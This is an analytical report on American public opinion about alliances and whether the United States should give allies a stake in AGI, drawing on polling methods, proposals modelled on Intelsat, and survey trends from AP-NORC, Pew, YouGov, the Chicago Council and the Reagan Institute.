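# American public opinion on alliances and on sharing advanced technology with allies

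## What a stake in AGI would mean and what polls can measure

The United States has defence treaties with dozens of countries, but American companies build the strongest AI systems. In 2025 and 2026 several policy researchers proposed that Washington offer some of these allies a stake in artificial general intelligence (AGI), the kind of AI that the leading companies are trying to build. An administration that took up the idea would have to spend money and political capital on it, so American voters' attitudes matter. Pollsters have asked Americans about alliances for half a century and about AI more recently, but they have seldom asked about both in one question.

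### AGI, allies and the five forms of stake

AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Forethought, a group that studies the governance of advanced AI, has used stricter definitions. Its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) requires AI to match the most capable humans in essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. Its *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) also requires the system to work more cheaply than the people it would replace. Few poll respondents will have any of these definitions in mind, so someone who pictures a better chatbot and someone who pictures the end of office work are in effect answering different questions.

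An ally is a country with a US defence treaty, such as the other members of NATO, Japan, South Korea or Australia. The public uses the word more loosely. In a February 2026 poll by AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research institute NORC at the University of Chicago, 54 percent of respondents called Israel a "close ally", although it has no defence treaty with the United States. For Japan the figure was 36 percent, and for South Korea 31 percent. When a pollster asks about "allies" without naming any, respondents may be thinking of a different set of countries from those with defence treaties.

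The least that Washington could offer allies is purchased access, in which their governments and firms pay to use American systems but own no part of them. Washington already promotes such sales through the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies put together packages of hardware, data, models and applications, and the packages that the Secretary of Commerce selects can get federal financing and faster export licences. Companies had filed 78 applications by July 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). An official quoted in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) said that American leadership in AI depends on exporting it to allies.

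The seller can also withdraw access. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it could comply only by disabling both models for all customers, including Americans. The government lifted the controls at the end of the month, but the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

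Joint development requires more of both sides. Allies contribute money, researchers, chips or sites, and help build the system. The usual example is a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory that its member states fund together. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) describes it as a jointly funded body that could also operate cutting-edge systems.

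A share of the gains means income from AGI, whether or not the ally helped build it. The 2026 plan from Forethought would reserve 10 percent of the equity in an AGI project for countries that agree to stop training their own frontier models. Half of that equity would be divided equally between the countries and half by population. This form of stake probably has the most obvious opponents in the United States, since the same equity could go to Americans.

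A say in the rules can carry little power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers several ways to run a joint project and judges a US-led partnership of companies and allied governments the more likely outcome. The US government would remain the main decision-maker. The other participants would be notified or consulted but would have no explicit right to decide anything.

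A veto would let allies stop something Washington wants to do. It is the most demanding form of stake, and it has a loose precedent in the satellite business.

### The Intelsat model

The United States, a group of European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set up Intelsat in 1964 to own and manage a global system of communications satellites. Members invested capital and paid for what they used. In exchange, they got satellite service, returns on their investment, free access to the technical data, and contracts for their firms when those firms were competitive on price and quality.

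Each member's votes depended on its usage. The United States started with 60.1 percent, and the rules on new members kept its share from falling below 50.5. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent. Canada, Japan and Australia together held 8.5 percent, so the United States also needed some European votes. No single ally had a veto, but the Europeans could block these decisions by voting together. For some of them, including budgets, contracts and launches, the additional share required fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could only delay them. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

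Forethought offers this history as evidence that the United States can keep primary control of a strategic technology while giving allies real influence. But the United States got the favourable terms of 1964 by promising to renegotiate them, and the definitive agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 percent. An administration that copied the model for AGI might have to defend the initial terms to voters, and then less favourable ones later.

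The 2026 plan, "Intelsat for AGI", combines all five forms. Countries outside the project that give up frontier training would get cheap, restricted access to its models and their share of equity. Nine founding members (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would invest in the project, host its data centres and earn returns. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, enough to carry most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founding members (six of the nine), so any four allies could block them.

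The plan also gives the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches for the data centres, half of which would be in the United States. This is meant to guard against the United States seizing the project once AGI exists. Few provisions seem easier to attack in a campaign advertisement. Forethought presents the plan as a work in progress that is almost certainly wrong in its specifics. The plan also extends beyond allies, since it would encourage China to join as a non-founding member.

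### Who does the polling, and whom they reach

Six organisations supply most of the relevant polling. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a foreign-policy think tank, has surveyed Americans on the subject since 1974. The Pew Research Center and Gallup poll on many subjects, including alliances and AI. The Reagan Institute, the Washington arm of Ronald Reagan's presidential foundation, commissions a yearly survey on defence. The other two are AP-NORC and the commercial firm YouGov.

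The three pollsters recruit respondents differently. AP-NORC uses AmeriSpeak, a probability panel. NORC picks households at random from a sampling frame that covers about 97 percent of the country, then recruits them by mail, email, telephone and home visits. Pew's American Trends Panel, which supplied the 3,507 interviews in Pew Research Center's *Republicans have become less likely to say NATO membership benefits the U.S.* (2026), also recruits by random sampling. YouGov uses an opt-in panel. For its *Alliances Experiment* (2026), it selected 1,106 panel members and weighted their answers by demographic traits, past votes and party to make the sample resemble U.S. adult citizens.

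Random selection is in principle sounder than opt-in recruitment, because everyone in the sampling frame has a known chance of inclusion, but most people decline. About 25 percent of the households that NORC approached joined the panel, and 26 percent of the members it invited completed the February survey, for a cumulative response rate of 6.6 percent. Both kinds of pollster therefore rely on weighting and assume that, after weighting, the people who answer resemble those who do not, though opt-in panels depend more on this assumption.

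The answers a poll offers also affect its results. YouGov let people say "not sure" on its four questions about help between the United States and its allies, and between 20 and 31 percent did. Another question in the same survey, on whether countries should always aid an ally or stick to their own values, did not offer that option, and the sample split 33 to 67. Some of those people presumably had no view. Even more people can be unsure about technology. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 33 percent were not sure whether the United States or China was ahead in AI, with almost no difference between the parties.

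Pollsters define party labels differently. AP-NORC asks people which party they belong to, then asks those who name neither which way they lean. It counts 39 percent of adults as Democrats and 36 percent as Republicans when it includes these leaners, and both figures are 10 points lower when it doesn't. Pew also groups leaners with their party. YouGov's tables list 415 of 1,106 respondents as independents, compared with 214 of 1,133 for AP-NORC, so YouGov presumably counts most leaners as independents. Republicans in YouGov's tables are therefore more committed on average than those in Pew's, and the two pollsters' partisan gaps are not directly comparable.

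### Sampling error, worked through

Suppose NORC had drawn 1,133 names from a hat that held every American adult, and all 1,133 had answered. The margin of error at the 95 percent level would then be

1.96 × √(0.25/n)

where n is the number of people. The 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no answer when opinion splits evenly (0.5 × 0.5), which is the worst case, and 1.96 is the number of standard errors either side of the true figure that takes in 95 percent of possible samples. For 1,133 people the result is 2.9 percentage points. AP-NORC published 4.0.

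Weighting accounts for the difference between the 4.0-point margin of error and the 2.9 points given by the simple formula. Of the people NORC interviewed, 541, or 48 percent, were Democrats or leaned Democratic. In the weighted results they are 39 percent. The average Democrat thus counted for about 0.8 of a person, and the average independent for about 1.3. This corrects the balance of the sample, but it also makes the result depend more on some people's answers than on others', so the result varies more from sample to sample. Statisticians measure this effect with the design effect, which is the true variance divided by the variance in the simple formula. Here it is (4.0/2.9)², or about 1.9, so the 1,133 interviews give roughly the same precision as a simple random sample of 600 people.

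YouGov publishes the spread of its weights, so readers can check how much weighting widens the margin of error. The weights have a mean of one and a standard deviation of 0.801. A common approximation sets the design effect at one plus the square of that deviation, which gives 1.64. The simple formula, which ignores weighting, gives a margin of 2.95 points for 1,106 people. Multiplying that by the square root of 1.64 gives 3.8 points, which matches the margin YouGov states.

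Margins widen for smaller groups. These are the figures for the AP-NORC poll, with leaners inside the parties:

| Group | Interviews | Simple formula | Published margin | Implied design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 1,133 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Democrats | 541 | 4.2 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| Republicans | 378 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Independents and others | 214 | 6.7 | 9.0 | 1.8 |

A partisan gap, the difference between the percentages of Democrats and Republicans who give the same answer, is subject to error from both groups. Because the groups consist of different people, their errors are independent, and the gap's margin of error is √(6.4² + 6.1²) ≈ 8.8 points. A six-point gap in a poll of this size may therefore be noise, while the 44-point gap that Pew Research Center found in March 2026 on whether the United States benefits from NATO is clearly real. A change in the gap is harder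 to establish because both polls contribute error. Between two polls like AP-NORC's, the gap would have to move by about 12.5 points (8.8 × √2) before anyone could be confident that it had changed.

The margin of error is slightly smaller for lopsided answers. It is about 3.7 points for the 70 percent who told AP-NORC that NATO membership is good for the United States. These margins don't account for errors caused by badly worded questions or by respondents who have never thought about the subject.

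### The question nobody has asked

No published survey appears to have asked Americans whether the United States should share AGI, or control over it, with its allies. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* describes one survey as the first large public survey about AGI in the United States, but that survey concerns regulation. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) also concerns regulation, and in it voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78 percent to 14.

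The closest question on joint development comes from Gallup, which asked in 2025 how the United States should advance its AI technology. The most popular answer, chosen by 42 percent, was a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, according to Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. The question was about AI in general and did not mention who would own or control the results. Gallup's summary of the next survey in the series, *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), does not report that the question was asked again.

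The closest poll on control is a survey of 2,000 adults that the research institute RAND ran in March and April 2025. RAND asked respondents, as AI systems grow more capable, "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" The choices included a multinational partnership, a public-private partnership, private firms and the US government. The most common answer was "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues treat this as having no opinion, and point out that more than half of those who did choose an arrangement picked one of the two partnerships. But a person who distrusts every institution on the list would also have answered "none of the above", and the two readings have quite different implications for an administration seeking public support for an offer. A "multinational partnership" could also include countries that are not allies, such as China.

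An experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, bears on whether the public wants allies to have a say in the rules. Respondents in seven countries saw pairs of invented regulatory proposals with varying features and chose which they preferred. In five of the countries they favoured international over national regulation, but the 2,012 Americans showed no clear preference either way. International regulation is broader than a say for allies, and a rule that binds every developer is different from giving allies a vote inside an American project.

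There appears to be no comparably close poll question about a share of the gains or a veto. The evidence has to come from polls on related subjects: what Americans think of their alliances, what they expect allies to pay, which weapons they would share, and how they feel about AI. These polls are better evidence of what Americans would oppose than of what they would support. If most people objected to selling allies access to advanced AI, they would be unlikely to favour a foreign veto over it, but support for sales or joint research would be only weak evidence of support for a veto. Even inferring opposition can be a mistake, because the forms of a stake cannot be strictly ranked by how much they concede. A voter might refuse to pay foreign governments a dividend and still be content to consult them on safety rules.

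## Three readings of the public: it permits, it resists, or it follows

No poll has asked Americans about giving allies a stake in AGI, so any estimate of their reaction has to start from a general view of how the public thinks about foreign policy. Some scholars and pollsters believe most Americans already want to work with allies, and that leaders are the ones who pull back. Others believe Americans value allies for defence but won't share control with them. A third group believes most people have no settled opinion on foreign policy and adopt the views of politicians they trust. All of them were writing about treaties, trade and NATO, so applying their views to AGI is an extrapolation.

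### The public permits

The fullest case for a permissive public is Page and Bouton's *The Foreign Policy Disconnect* (2006), which draws on the Chicago Council's surveys from 1974 to 2004. It starts from the premise that Americans collectively hold real opinions about foreign policy, even though many individuals know little about it. In *A Disconnect Between Foreign Policymakers and the Public?*, a draft of one of the book's chapters, Page and Jacobs give two reasons: people borrow judgments from others who know more, and their remaining errors tend to cancel out, because for everyone who overrates an ally someone else underrates it. But errors cancel only if people make them independently. If a president gives millions of supporters the same mistaken idea, the mistake will show up in the average.

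The next premise is that these opinions favour cooperation and majorities in both parties share them. In 2002, for instance, 76 percent of the public wanted the United States to take part in the International Criminal Court, compared with 45 percent of the officials surveyed. The court can prosecute citizens of its member states, so joining means accepting some outside authority. Support for joining is therefore more relevant than general warmth towards allies to the question of giving them a say in the rules, although some respondents presumably didn't know what the court does.

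The last premise is that retreats from cooperation start with leaders. In eight surveys between 1974 and 2002, the Council asked identically worded questions, 1,153 in all, of the public and of officials in Congress and the administration. Page and Jacobs found that the two groups differed by 10 points or more on 73 percent of the questions, and that their majorities took opposite sides on 26 percent. The average survey reached only about 78 officials, and the Council did not choose them at random. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 11 points, so a 10-point gap on a single question means little. But more than half of the gaps were 20 points or wider, which is hard to explain by chance.

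Not all of these gaps support the permissive case. The public was keener than officials on treaties and the United Nations, but officials were much keener on defending allies, which is the central promise of an alliance. In 2002, the share of officials who would send troops if North Korea invaded South Korea was 51 percentage points higher than the share of the public who would.

The Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2025) also argues that if American policy is undercutting alliances today, public discontent is not the cause. It reports that 60 percent of Americans want the country to make major foreign policy decisions mainly in consultation with its major allies, while 21 percent want it to decide alone. *Mind the Gap*, in The National Interest, notes that Bouton was the Council's president, so this support for the book is not fully independent.

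Karl Rove, George W. Bush's chief political strategist, makes a conservative version of this argument in *How Isolationist Are Trump's Voters?* (2025), which uses Reagan Institute polling to argue that Americans are not turning isolationist. In that poll, 79 percent of MAGA Republicans, those who identify with Donald Trump's "Make America Great Again" movement, wanted the United States to be more engaged and take the lead, compared with 57 percent of Democrats. But a voter who wants America to lead may not want it to share decisions, so the poll is weak evidence of support for anything beyond purchased access.

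If the public permits sharing advanced technology with allies, an administration could offer them joint development or a say in the rules without first changing many people's minds. Its main opponents would be in Congress, the agencies and the AI companies.

### The public resists

Trubowitz and Burgoon make the scholarly case that the public resists in *Geopolitics and Democracy* (2023). They distinguish two things usually grouped together as "internationalism": "power", which is investment in military strength, and "partnership", which is support for open trade, international institutions and joint governance. Partnership has what they call sovereignty costs, because a government that commits itself to common rules gives up some freedom to decide for itself. Liberal internationalists want both power and partnership, while nationalists want a strong military and as little partnership as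 possible.

The distinction between spending money and giving up authority explains how someone could support NATO and still oppose giving allies a stake in AGI. NATO asks Americans for some of both, but its most visible burden on them is financial. A foreign vote on whether an American-led project may release a model would take some authority away from Americans.

Trubowitz and Burgoon argue that voters in Western democracies accepted some loss of sovereignty during the Cold War because the Soviet threat made cooperation seem necessary and the welfare state protected people from the economic risks of open markets. When the threat disappeared, governments opened markets further and gave international bodies more authority, but social protection no longer kept pace. Voters who lost out turned to parties that promised to take back control. Trubowitz and Burgoon call the result a "solvency gap",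 meaning that governments have made more international commitments than their publics will support.

Trubowitz and Burgoon's *The Retreat of the West* (2020) covers 24 democracies and concludes that domestic support for liberal internationalism had been receding for 25 years. It infers voters' support from what parties promised in their manifestos and how many votes those parties won. This measure is crude in the United States, where two parties take nearly all the votes. A vote for Trump because of inflation or immigration also counts as a vote against partnership. The decline is therefore compatible with polls in which most Americans speak well of allies.

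Resistance also need not come from a majority of the public. Trubowitz said in a Council on Foreign Relations podcast interview, *The Anti-Globalization Backlash, With Peter Trubowitz*, that fewer than half of voters respond to the fear of losing control, but enough do to give politicians an opening. American institutions can magnify this minority's influence. Kupchan and Trubowitz (2025) point out in *A Middle Way for American Foreign Policy* that the Senate and the Electoral College give extra weight to rural states, where scepticism about globalisation is stronger. If an administration put its offer into a formal treaty, 34 of the 100 senators could block it.

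Critics of NATO also object to its cost. In *Led by Republicans, Americans' Support for NATO Fades*, published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, Tuccille (2026) writes that the other members relied on American protection for decades. In 2025 the United States accounted for 52 percent of the alliance's combined GDP and 60 percent of its defence spending. Tuccille also argues that interests have diverged, since Europeans worry mostly about Russia while American interests extend much further, and that the alliance has perhaps outlived its usefulness. A reader who agrees would probably see equity in an American AGI project as another subsidy to countries that can pay for themselves.

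Polling by the Institute for Global Affairs, a research group at the consultancy Eurasia Group, supports a more modest claim. Its *Reckless Peacemaker?* (2025), based on an October 2025 survey of 1,000 Americans, described "a fractured electorate with little consensus" on American power and purpose. A public can be divided without being hostile, but allies who invest in data centres would need the arrangement to outlast the administration that offered it, and that is difficult when the parties disagree about what alliances are for.

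Scholars have argued since at least 2010 about how much support liberal internationalism has in the United States. Stephen Chaudoin, Helen Milner and Dustin Tingley maintained that it was alive and well. Kupchan and Trubowitz replied in *The illusion of liberal internationalism's revival* (2010) that polarisation had badly weakened support for it in both parties, and that their opponents' data on votes in Congress and public opinion did not show otherwise. Part of the dispute is about what counts as support. Page and Bouton look for majorities, while Kupchan and Trubowitz look for agreement between the parties. If nearly all Democrats and a third of Republicans favour a policy, it has a majority but not agreement between the parties.

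Even on this view, the United States could share research and influence if Americans got something in return. Kupchan and Trubowitz suggest offering allies preferential access to American research and development programmes to encourage them to spend more on defence. They would also give other countries a greater voice at the United Nations if those countries contributed more.

Trubowitz and Burgoon blame the backlash on international openness without protection at home. Their theory suggests that Americans would be least willing to pay allies a share of the gains while AI was displacing American workers. This fits Page and Bouton's finding that Americans cared as much about protecting jobs as about security from attack. A serious threat from China, or a generous programme for displaced workers, should make the public more willing to share.

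### The public follows

The idea that leaders shape opinion on foreign policy is old. Hans Morgenthau, a founder of the realist school of international relations, thought that a government should lead public opinion because leaders continually make and remake it. Realists of his generation distrusted the public's judgment, but the modern argument doesn't depend on that. Most people have little reason to study alliance policy, so they rely on signals from politicians or other figures they trust, known as elite cues. The public tends to agree with the leaders of both parties when those leaders agree with each other, but when they disagree, their supporters divide, including many who had no opinion before.

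The argument should apply especially strongly to AGI, which few voters have had to consider as a foreign policy question. Many are unsure even about much older commitments. In April, 28 percent of respondents to YouGov's *International Institutions* (2026) were not sure whether the United States should keep its commitment to defend NATO allies.

Tuccille concludes that Trump's supporters are adopting his doubts about NATO. Trump bought newspaper advertisements in 1987 asking why rich allies did not pay for American protection, and he has criticised NATO ever since. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of Republicans who told Pew that the United States benefits from NATO membership fell from 49 to 38 percent. Republicans may also have been reacting to NATO allies' decision not to support the American campaign against Iran.

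The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found a similar pattern among Republicans. Of those who considered themselves supporters of Trump more than of the party, 28 percent viewed continued NATO membership favourably, compared with 59 percent of those who put the party first. This comparison can't show whether Trump's supporters took their view of NATO from him, since people who already disliked NATO had a reason to prefer him.

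Page and Jacobs reject the idea that leaders can easily persuade the public. They examined six prominent issues on which officials and the public had at some point differed widely. If officials were good at persuasion, the gaps should have narrowed between 1974 and 2002, but all six were wider at the end. Page and Jacobs allow for exceptions, such as the months before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the executive controlled much of the information and had bipartisan support. A secretive AGI project could meet the same conditions, at least for a while.

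But their test compares officials as a group with the public as a group, so it could miss people following the leaders of their own party. If Republicans move one way and Democrats the other, the national average may hardly change. Something like this has happened in answers to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' question about consulting allies. Between 1974 and 2025, support for consultation rose from 51 to 60 percent overall, but fell from 54 to 43 percent among Republicans and rose from 53 to 74 percent among Democrats.

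If the public follows its political leaders, a poll taken before an offer to share technology with an ally would be a poor guide to how people would react. Their reaction would depend on which president made the offer and whether the other party's leaders attacked it.

### Where the readings part

The firmness of public support for alliances matters to all three readings. If the first is right and the public permits, support should survive bad news and a mention of the cost. Bad news has already affected what Americans expect of allies. In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Transatlantic Publics Lose Confidence That Allies Will Help in Event of Attack*, 47 percent of Americans expected European allies to help defend the United States, down from 62 percent a year earlier. People who expect less from allies may still want to keep them, but they have less reason to reward them.

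Whether Republicans share this support seems to depend on the question. According to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Strong Bipartisan Support for NATO Ahead of 2026 Summit* (2026), 55 percent of Republicans think the alliance with Europe makes the United States stronger. That is 12 points more than the share who wanted to consult allies on major decisions a year earlier. Compared with the alliance question, the consultation question is closer to asking whether allies should have a say in the rules, and much closer to asking whether they should have a veto.

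Another disagreement is over what allies must give in return. Hoff (2026), in *Americans are not giving up on NATO*, describes support for the alliance as broad and resilient, but adds that Americans expect Europe to do its share. Higher defence spending might satisfy that expectation for NATO. Voters might want something different in exchange for sharing AGI, such as money for the project or a promise not to build a rival system. If they object to sharing control at all, no contribution would persuade them to give allies a veto.

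It is also unclear whether goodwill towards allies extends to sharing technology with them. According to Page and Jacobs, the public has regularly been more opposed than officials to military aid and selling weapons abroad. In 2002, 95 percent of officials but only 60 percent of the public favoured sharing intelligence to combat terrorism. Americans may be more willing to sign agreements with other countries than to hand over things that give the United States an advantage.

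Feelings about AI could make people more or less willing to share it with allies. A person who fears AGI might want other governments to help supervise it, or might want nobody to build it. Someone who mainly wants to beat China could see allies as a source of chips and researchers, or as a way for secrets to leak.

The last disagreement is over whether public opinion constrains governments at all. If officials can side against the majority on a quarter of foreign policy questions, an administration might give allies a stake that most voters would reject. Page and Jacobs think such policies are fragile, and cite Vietnam. Lyndon Johnson's administration tracked public opinion closely but escalated against it in important respects, expecting to win people over later. An AGI partnership could be fragile in the same way if voters took little notice of the original agreement but objected the first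 time allies used their votes to block something Washington wanted.

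## How firm support for alliances is

Most Americans think their country gains from its alliances, and on several questions the share who think so reached a record high in 2025. In 2026, however, fewer called particular countries allies, and fewer expected Europeans to help in a war. None of these polls mentions AI, but they can show how much goodwill towards allies an administration would start with, and how easily events or a change in question wording could reduce it.

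### The belief that alliances pay

In July 2025 the Chicago Council on Global Affairs asked 2,148 adults who benefits from American security alliances in Europe, East Asia and the Middle East. The Council combined those who said only the United States benefits with those who said both it and its allies do. Together they made up 68 percent for the European alliances, 72 percent for the East Asian ones and 67 percent for those in the Middle East. All three figures were the highest the Council had recorded, and the European one had risen from 64 percent in 2023. The question is a weak test of support, however, because someone who thinks Washington pays far too much for a small return can still answer that both sides benefit.

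The Council also asks how effective alliances and other foreign policy tools are. In the same survey, 55 percent called maintaining alliances a "very effective" way to achieve American goals, while 48 percent said the same of superior military power. The share for alliances was 32 percent in 2015, 55 percent in January 2020 and 46 percent in 2024, so it rose nine points in the last year. These swings suggest that people don't hold this opinion firmly.

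Support for the NATO commitment has been steadier. In May 2025, 73 percent of Americans wanted to maintain or increase it, close to the results of Chicago Council on Global Affairs surveys since 2002. Fewer, 57 percent, told the Council (2025) that cooperation between NATO's North American and European members makes the United States safer. Some Americans seem to want to keep the commitment even if they don't think it protects them.

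In its 2026 update, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs asked whether the alliance with Europe makes the United States stronger or weaker in the world. Majorities in both parties and 49 percent of independents chose "stronger", and about one in ten chose "weaker". These results don't show whether the 2025 record has held, because the question differs too much from the earlier one.

The Korea Economic Institute of America's *What Americans Think of the U.S.-South Korea Alliance Before the Midterms* (2026) is a better guide. The institute, a Washington think tank, surveyed 1,207 adults through YouGov between 21 August and 1 September 2026. Seventy-five percent thought alliances mostly benefit the United States (19 percent) or benefit both sides (56 percent). The question covers alliances in general and the respondents came from an opt-in panel, so the seven-point difference from the Council's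 European figure means little. But the institute has run its own survey every year since 2020 and describes opinion on alliances as steady since 2025.

Support held steady even though Americans became less worried about China over the same period. The share who told the institute that China was a critical threat fell from 48 to 37 percent in a year. *Americans, Foreign Policy, and the 2026 Midterms* (Smeltz, Kafura and colleagues, 2026) reports that 57 percent preferred cooperating with Beijing to limiting its power, up from 40 percent in 2024. Trubowitz and Burgoon's theory implies that support for partnership should weaken when threats recede. That support hasn't weakened yet, but the theory concerns changes over decades, and worry about China has been falling for only a year or two.

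Support for NATO has changed more. AP-NORC asks whether membership is good for the country, bad for it or neither. The share answering "good" fell from 65 percent in April 2022 to 61 percent in February 2024 and 57 percent in March 2025, then jumped to 70 percent in February 2026. Most of that gain came from people who had been neutral, whose share fell from 31 to 20 percent, while the share answering "bad" only slipped from 11 to 9 percent. These new supporters could become neutral again.

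A different question about the same alliance can give a much lower figure. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 citizens between 17 February and 20 March 2026, a period that includes AP-NORC's fieldwork. It found that 38 percent had a favourable opinion of NATO, 18 percent had an unfavourable one, and 44 percent had neither. Yet 61 percent said it was at least moderately important for the United States to remain a member, so some Americans apparently see NATO as useful without having a favourable opinion of it.

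Much of the support is also mild. In AP-NORC's February poll, 73 percent said that using American nuclear weapons to protect allies that have none should be at least a moderate priority, but only 27 percent called it a high one, while 60 percent gave high priority to international efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons. An offer of AGI to allies would probably need supporters who care enough to defend it against opponents, and polls that count every favourable answer equally can't show how many such supporters there are.

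### Falling ratings of individual allies

The Reagan Institute asks Americans whether each of a list of countries is an ally or an enemy. Its *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026), conducted between 4 and 12 November, just after the midterm elections, found that ratings of allies had fallen "across the board". In one year the share calling Britain an ally fell from 86 to 78 percent, Canada from 84 to 73, Japan from 74 to 67 and Poland from 74 to 66, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Half of young Americans see Israel as an enemy*.

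Chance is an unlikely explanation. The Reagan Institute's *US National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2025), which supplies the earlier figures, had 2,507 respondents. Even if the 2026 sample were half that size, the margin of error for a change between the two surveys would be only about 3.4 points before weighting.

AP-NORC had found movement in the opposite direction between March 2025 and February 2026, when the share of Americans calling Britain a "close ally" rose from 49 to 56 percent and the share calling Germany one rose from 27 to 36 percent. AP-NORC asked only half of each poll's respondents these questions, so the margin of error on these changes is seven or eight points. The rise for Germany is probably real, but the rise for Britain may not be.

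The two pollsters' results differ less than they appear to, because the pollsters group answers differently. AP-NORC separates "close allies" from countries that are "friendly but not close allies", whereas the Reagan figures combine "strong ally" with "something of an ally". Adding AP-NORC's two categories together allows a rough comparison. The table lists the results by date and includes Ukraine and Israel, which have no defence treaty with the United States.

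| Share calling the country an ally of any kind (%) | AP-NORC, March 2025 | Reagan Institute, November 2025 | AP-NORC, February 2026 | Reagan Institute, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 80 | 86 | 87 | 78 |
| Canada | 75 | 84 | 79 | 73 |
| Japan | not asked | 74 | 71 | 67 |
| Ukraine | 61 | 75 | 73 | 65 |
| Israel | 68 | 66 | 73 | 58 |

All five countries had lower ratings in November 2026 than in either of the two previous polls. Small differences between the pollsters mean little, because AP-NORC also offers the answer "not friendly but not enemies". But the most likely explanation is that opinion of these allies worsened after February 2026, so AP-NORC's favorable results were probably accurate in February but out of date by November.

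Some of the decline is much older. According to RealClearPolling's *Hegseth Plan To Refocus Army Near Home Popular, Appetite for Intervention Persists*, only one of the 15 countries in the 2025 Reagan survey, Ukraine, had gained since the institute began tracking the question in 2018. Japan had dropped from 86 to 74 percent. Yet Americans can evidently value alliances more while thinking less of individual allies. In 2025 the Chicago Council recorded its highest ever share seeing a benefit from alliances in East Asia. The Reagan Institute's *Reagan National Defense Survey Shows Record Public Support* (2025) put favourability towards NATO at a record 68 percent in the same survey that showed Japan's decline.

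One reason may be that people answering the Reagan question are describing a relationship, and relationships have worsened. Donald Trump has threatened to annex Canada, whose rating fell furthest of the five, and has demanded Greenland from Denmark. In 2026 polling by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, half of Americans thought relations with Europe had been damaged but would probably improve under a new administration. Only 12 percent thought the damage was beyond repair.

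The share of Americans who expect European allies to help the United States fell from 62 to 47 percent within a year. Wording may explain part of the fall, because the Council describes the first figure as confidence that allies would come to America's defence and the second as an expectation that they would help. European governments' refusal to join the war in Iran probably explains more of it.

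Americans can lose faith in allies for opposite reasons. One person may think that Trump has driven Canada and Europe away, and another that Europeans let the United States down over Iran. Both would tell a pollster that they no longer count on Europe, but the first might support offering allies a share in AGI to repair the relationship, while the second would see no reason to reward them. The national figures don't separate these two groups, so they are a limited guide to how Americans would view such an offer.

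### How the preceding questions change the answer

In late March 2026 YouGov asked "Does the U.S. need help from allies?" in two surveys with overlapping dates. In one, 60 percent answered yes and 19 percent no. In the other, 44 percent answered yes and 26 percent no. An administration and its opponents could therefore each cite a YouGov survey as proof of opposite claims about whether most Americans think they need allies.

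Respondents in the two surveys had answered different questions beforehand. In the survey that produced 60 percent, a random half of the 1,106 respondents had just been asked about the war in Iran: whether American military action was justified, how Trump was handling it, how deeply the United States should be involved and who was taking the lead. The other half had answered similar questions about Ukraine. In the survey that produced 44 percent, the 1,098 respondents had been asked whether allies should help the United States if it asked, and whether the United States should help them. Perhaps people can more easily picture what allies would contribute when they have a real war in mind than when they have been thinking about favours in the abstract.

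Sampling error can't explain the 16-point gap between the two surveys. Their margins of error are 3.8 and 4.2 points, so the margin for the difference between them is about 5.7 points.

The two groups of respondents also look similar. In each survey, 32 percent thought the military action in Iran was justified. The shares saying that allies need American help were 56 and 57 percent, and the shares saying that allies should help the United States were 52 and 53 percent. But the results differed again on whether the United States should help its allies, with 64 percent in favour in the survey that began with the wars and 54 percent in the other. It would be odd for two samples that match on Iran and on what allies need to differ by chance on only these two questions.

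This is only suggestive evidence that the preceding questions caused the gap. YouGov drew two separate samples instead of assigning people to the two surveys at random, so the samples may differ in ways that the shared questions don't measure. The surveys also contained 102 and 111 other questions whose results YouGov did not report, and some of those may have influenced the answers.

YouGov did randomise the order of questions within each survey, but the order had little clear effect on answers to this one. Of the people who considered Iran first, 63 percent said that the United States needs help, compared with 58 percent of those who considered Ukraine first. In the other survey, the figures for the two halves were 47 and 41 percent. With about 550 people in each half, the margin of error for each difference is about eight points, so both could be noise. To establish the cause of the larger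 gap between the surveys, YouGov would have to put both sets of opening questions in one survey and assign them at random.

YouGov concluded from the experiments that anyone interpreting opinion on alliances has to consider the surrounding questions. This caution should apply even more to AGI, because people have had less time to form a view on it. Most respondents might favour sharing AGI with allies if a poll first asked about Chinese competition, but oppose it if the poll first asked about job losses. A swing of 16 points would turn 58 percent support into 42 percent.

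### What a formal commitment adds

Americans' ratings of allies fell in 2026, but their willingness to defend them held up fairly well. In a Reagan Institute (2026) survey of 1,555 people in May and June, 72 percent favoured a military response to an attack on a NATO ally, and a majority in its November survey still favoured defending one. The Korea Economic Institute of America found that 71 percent would use American troops to defend South Korea against North Korea.

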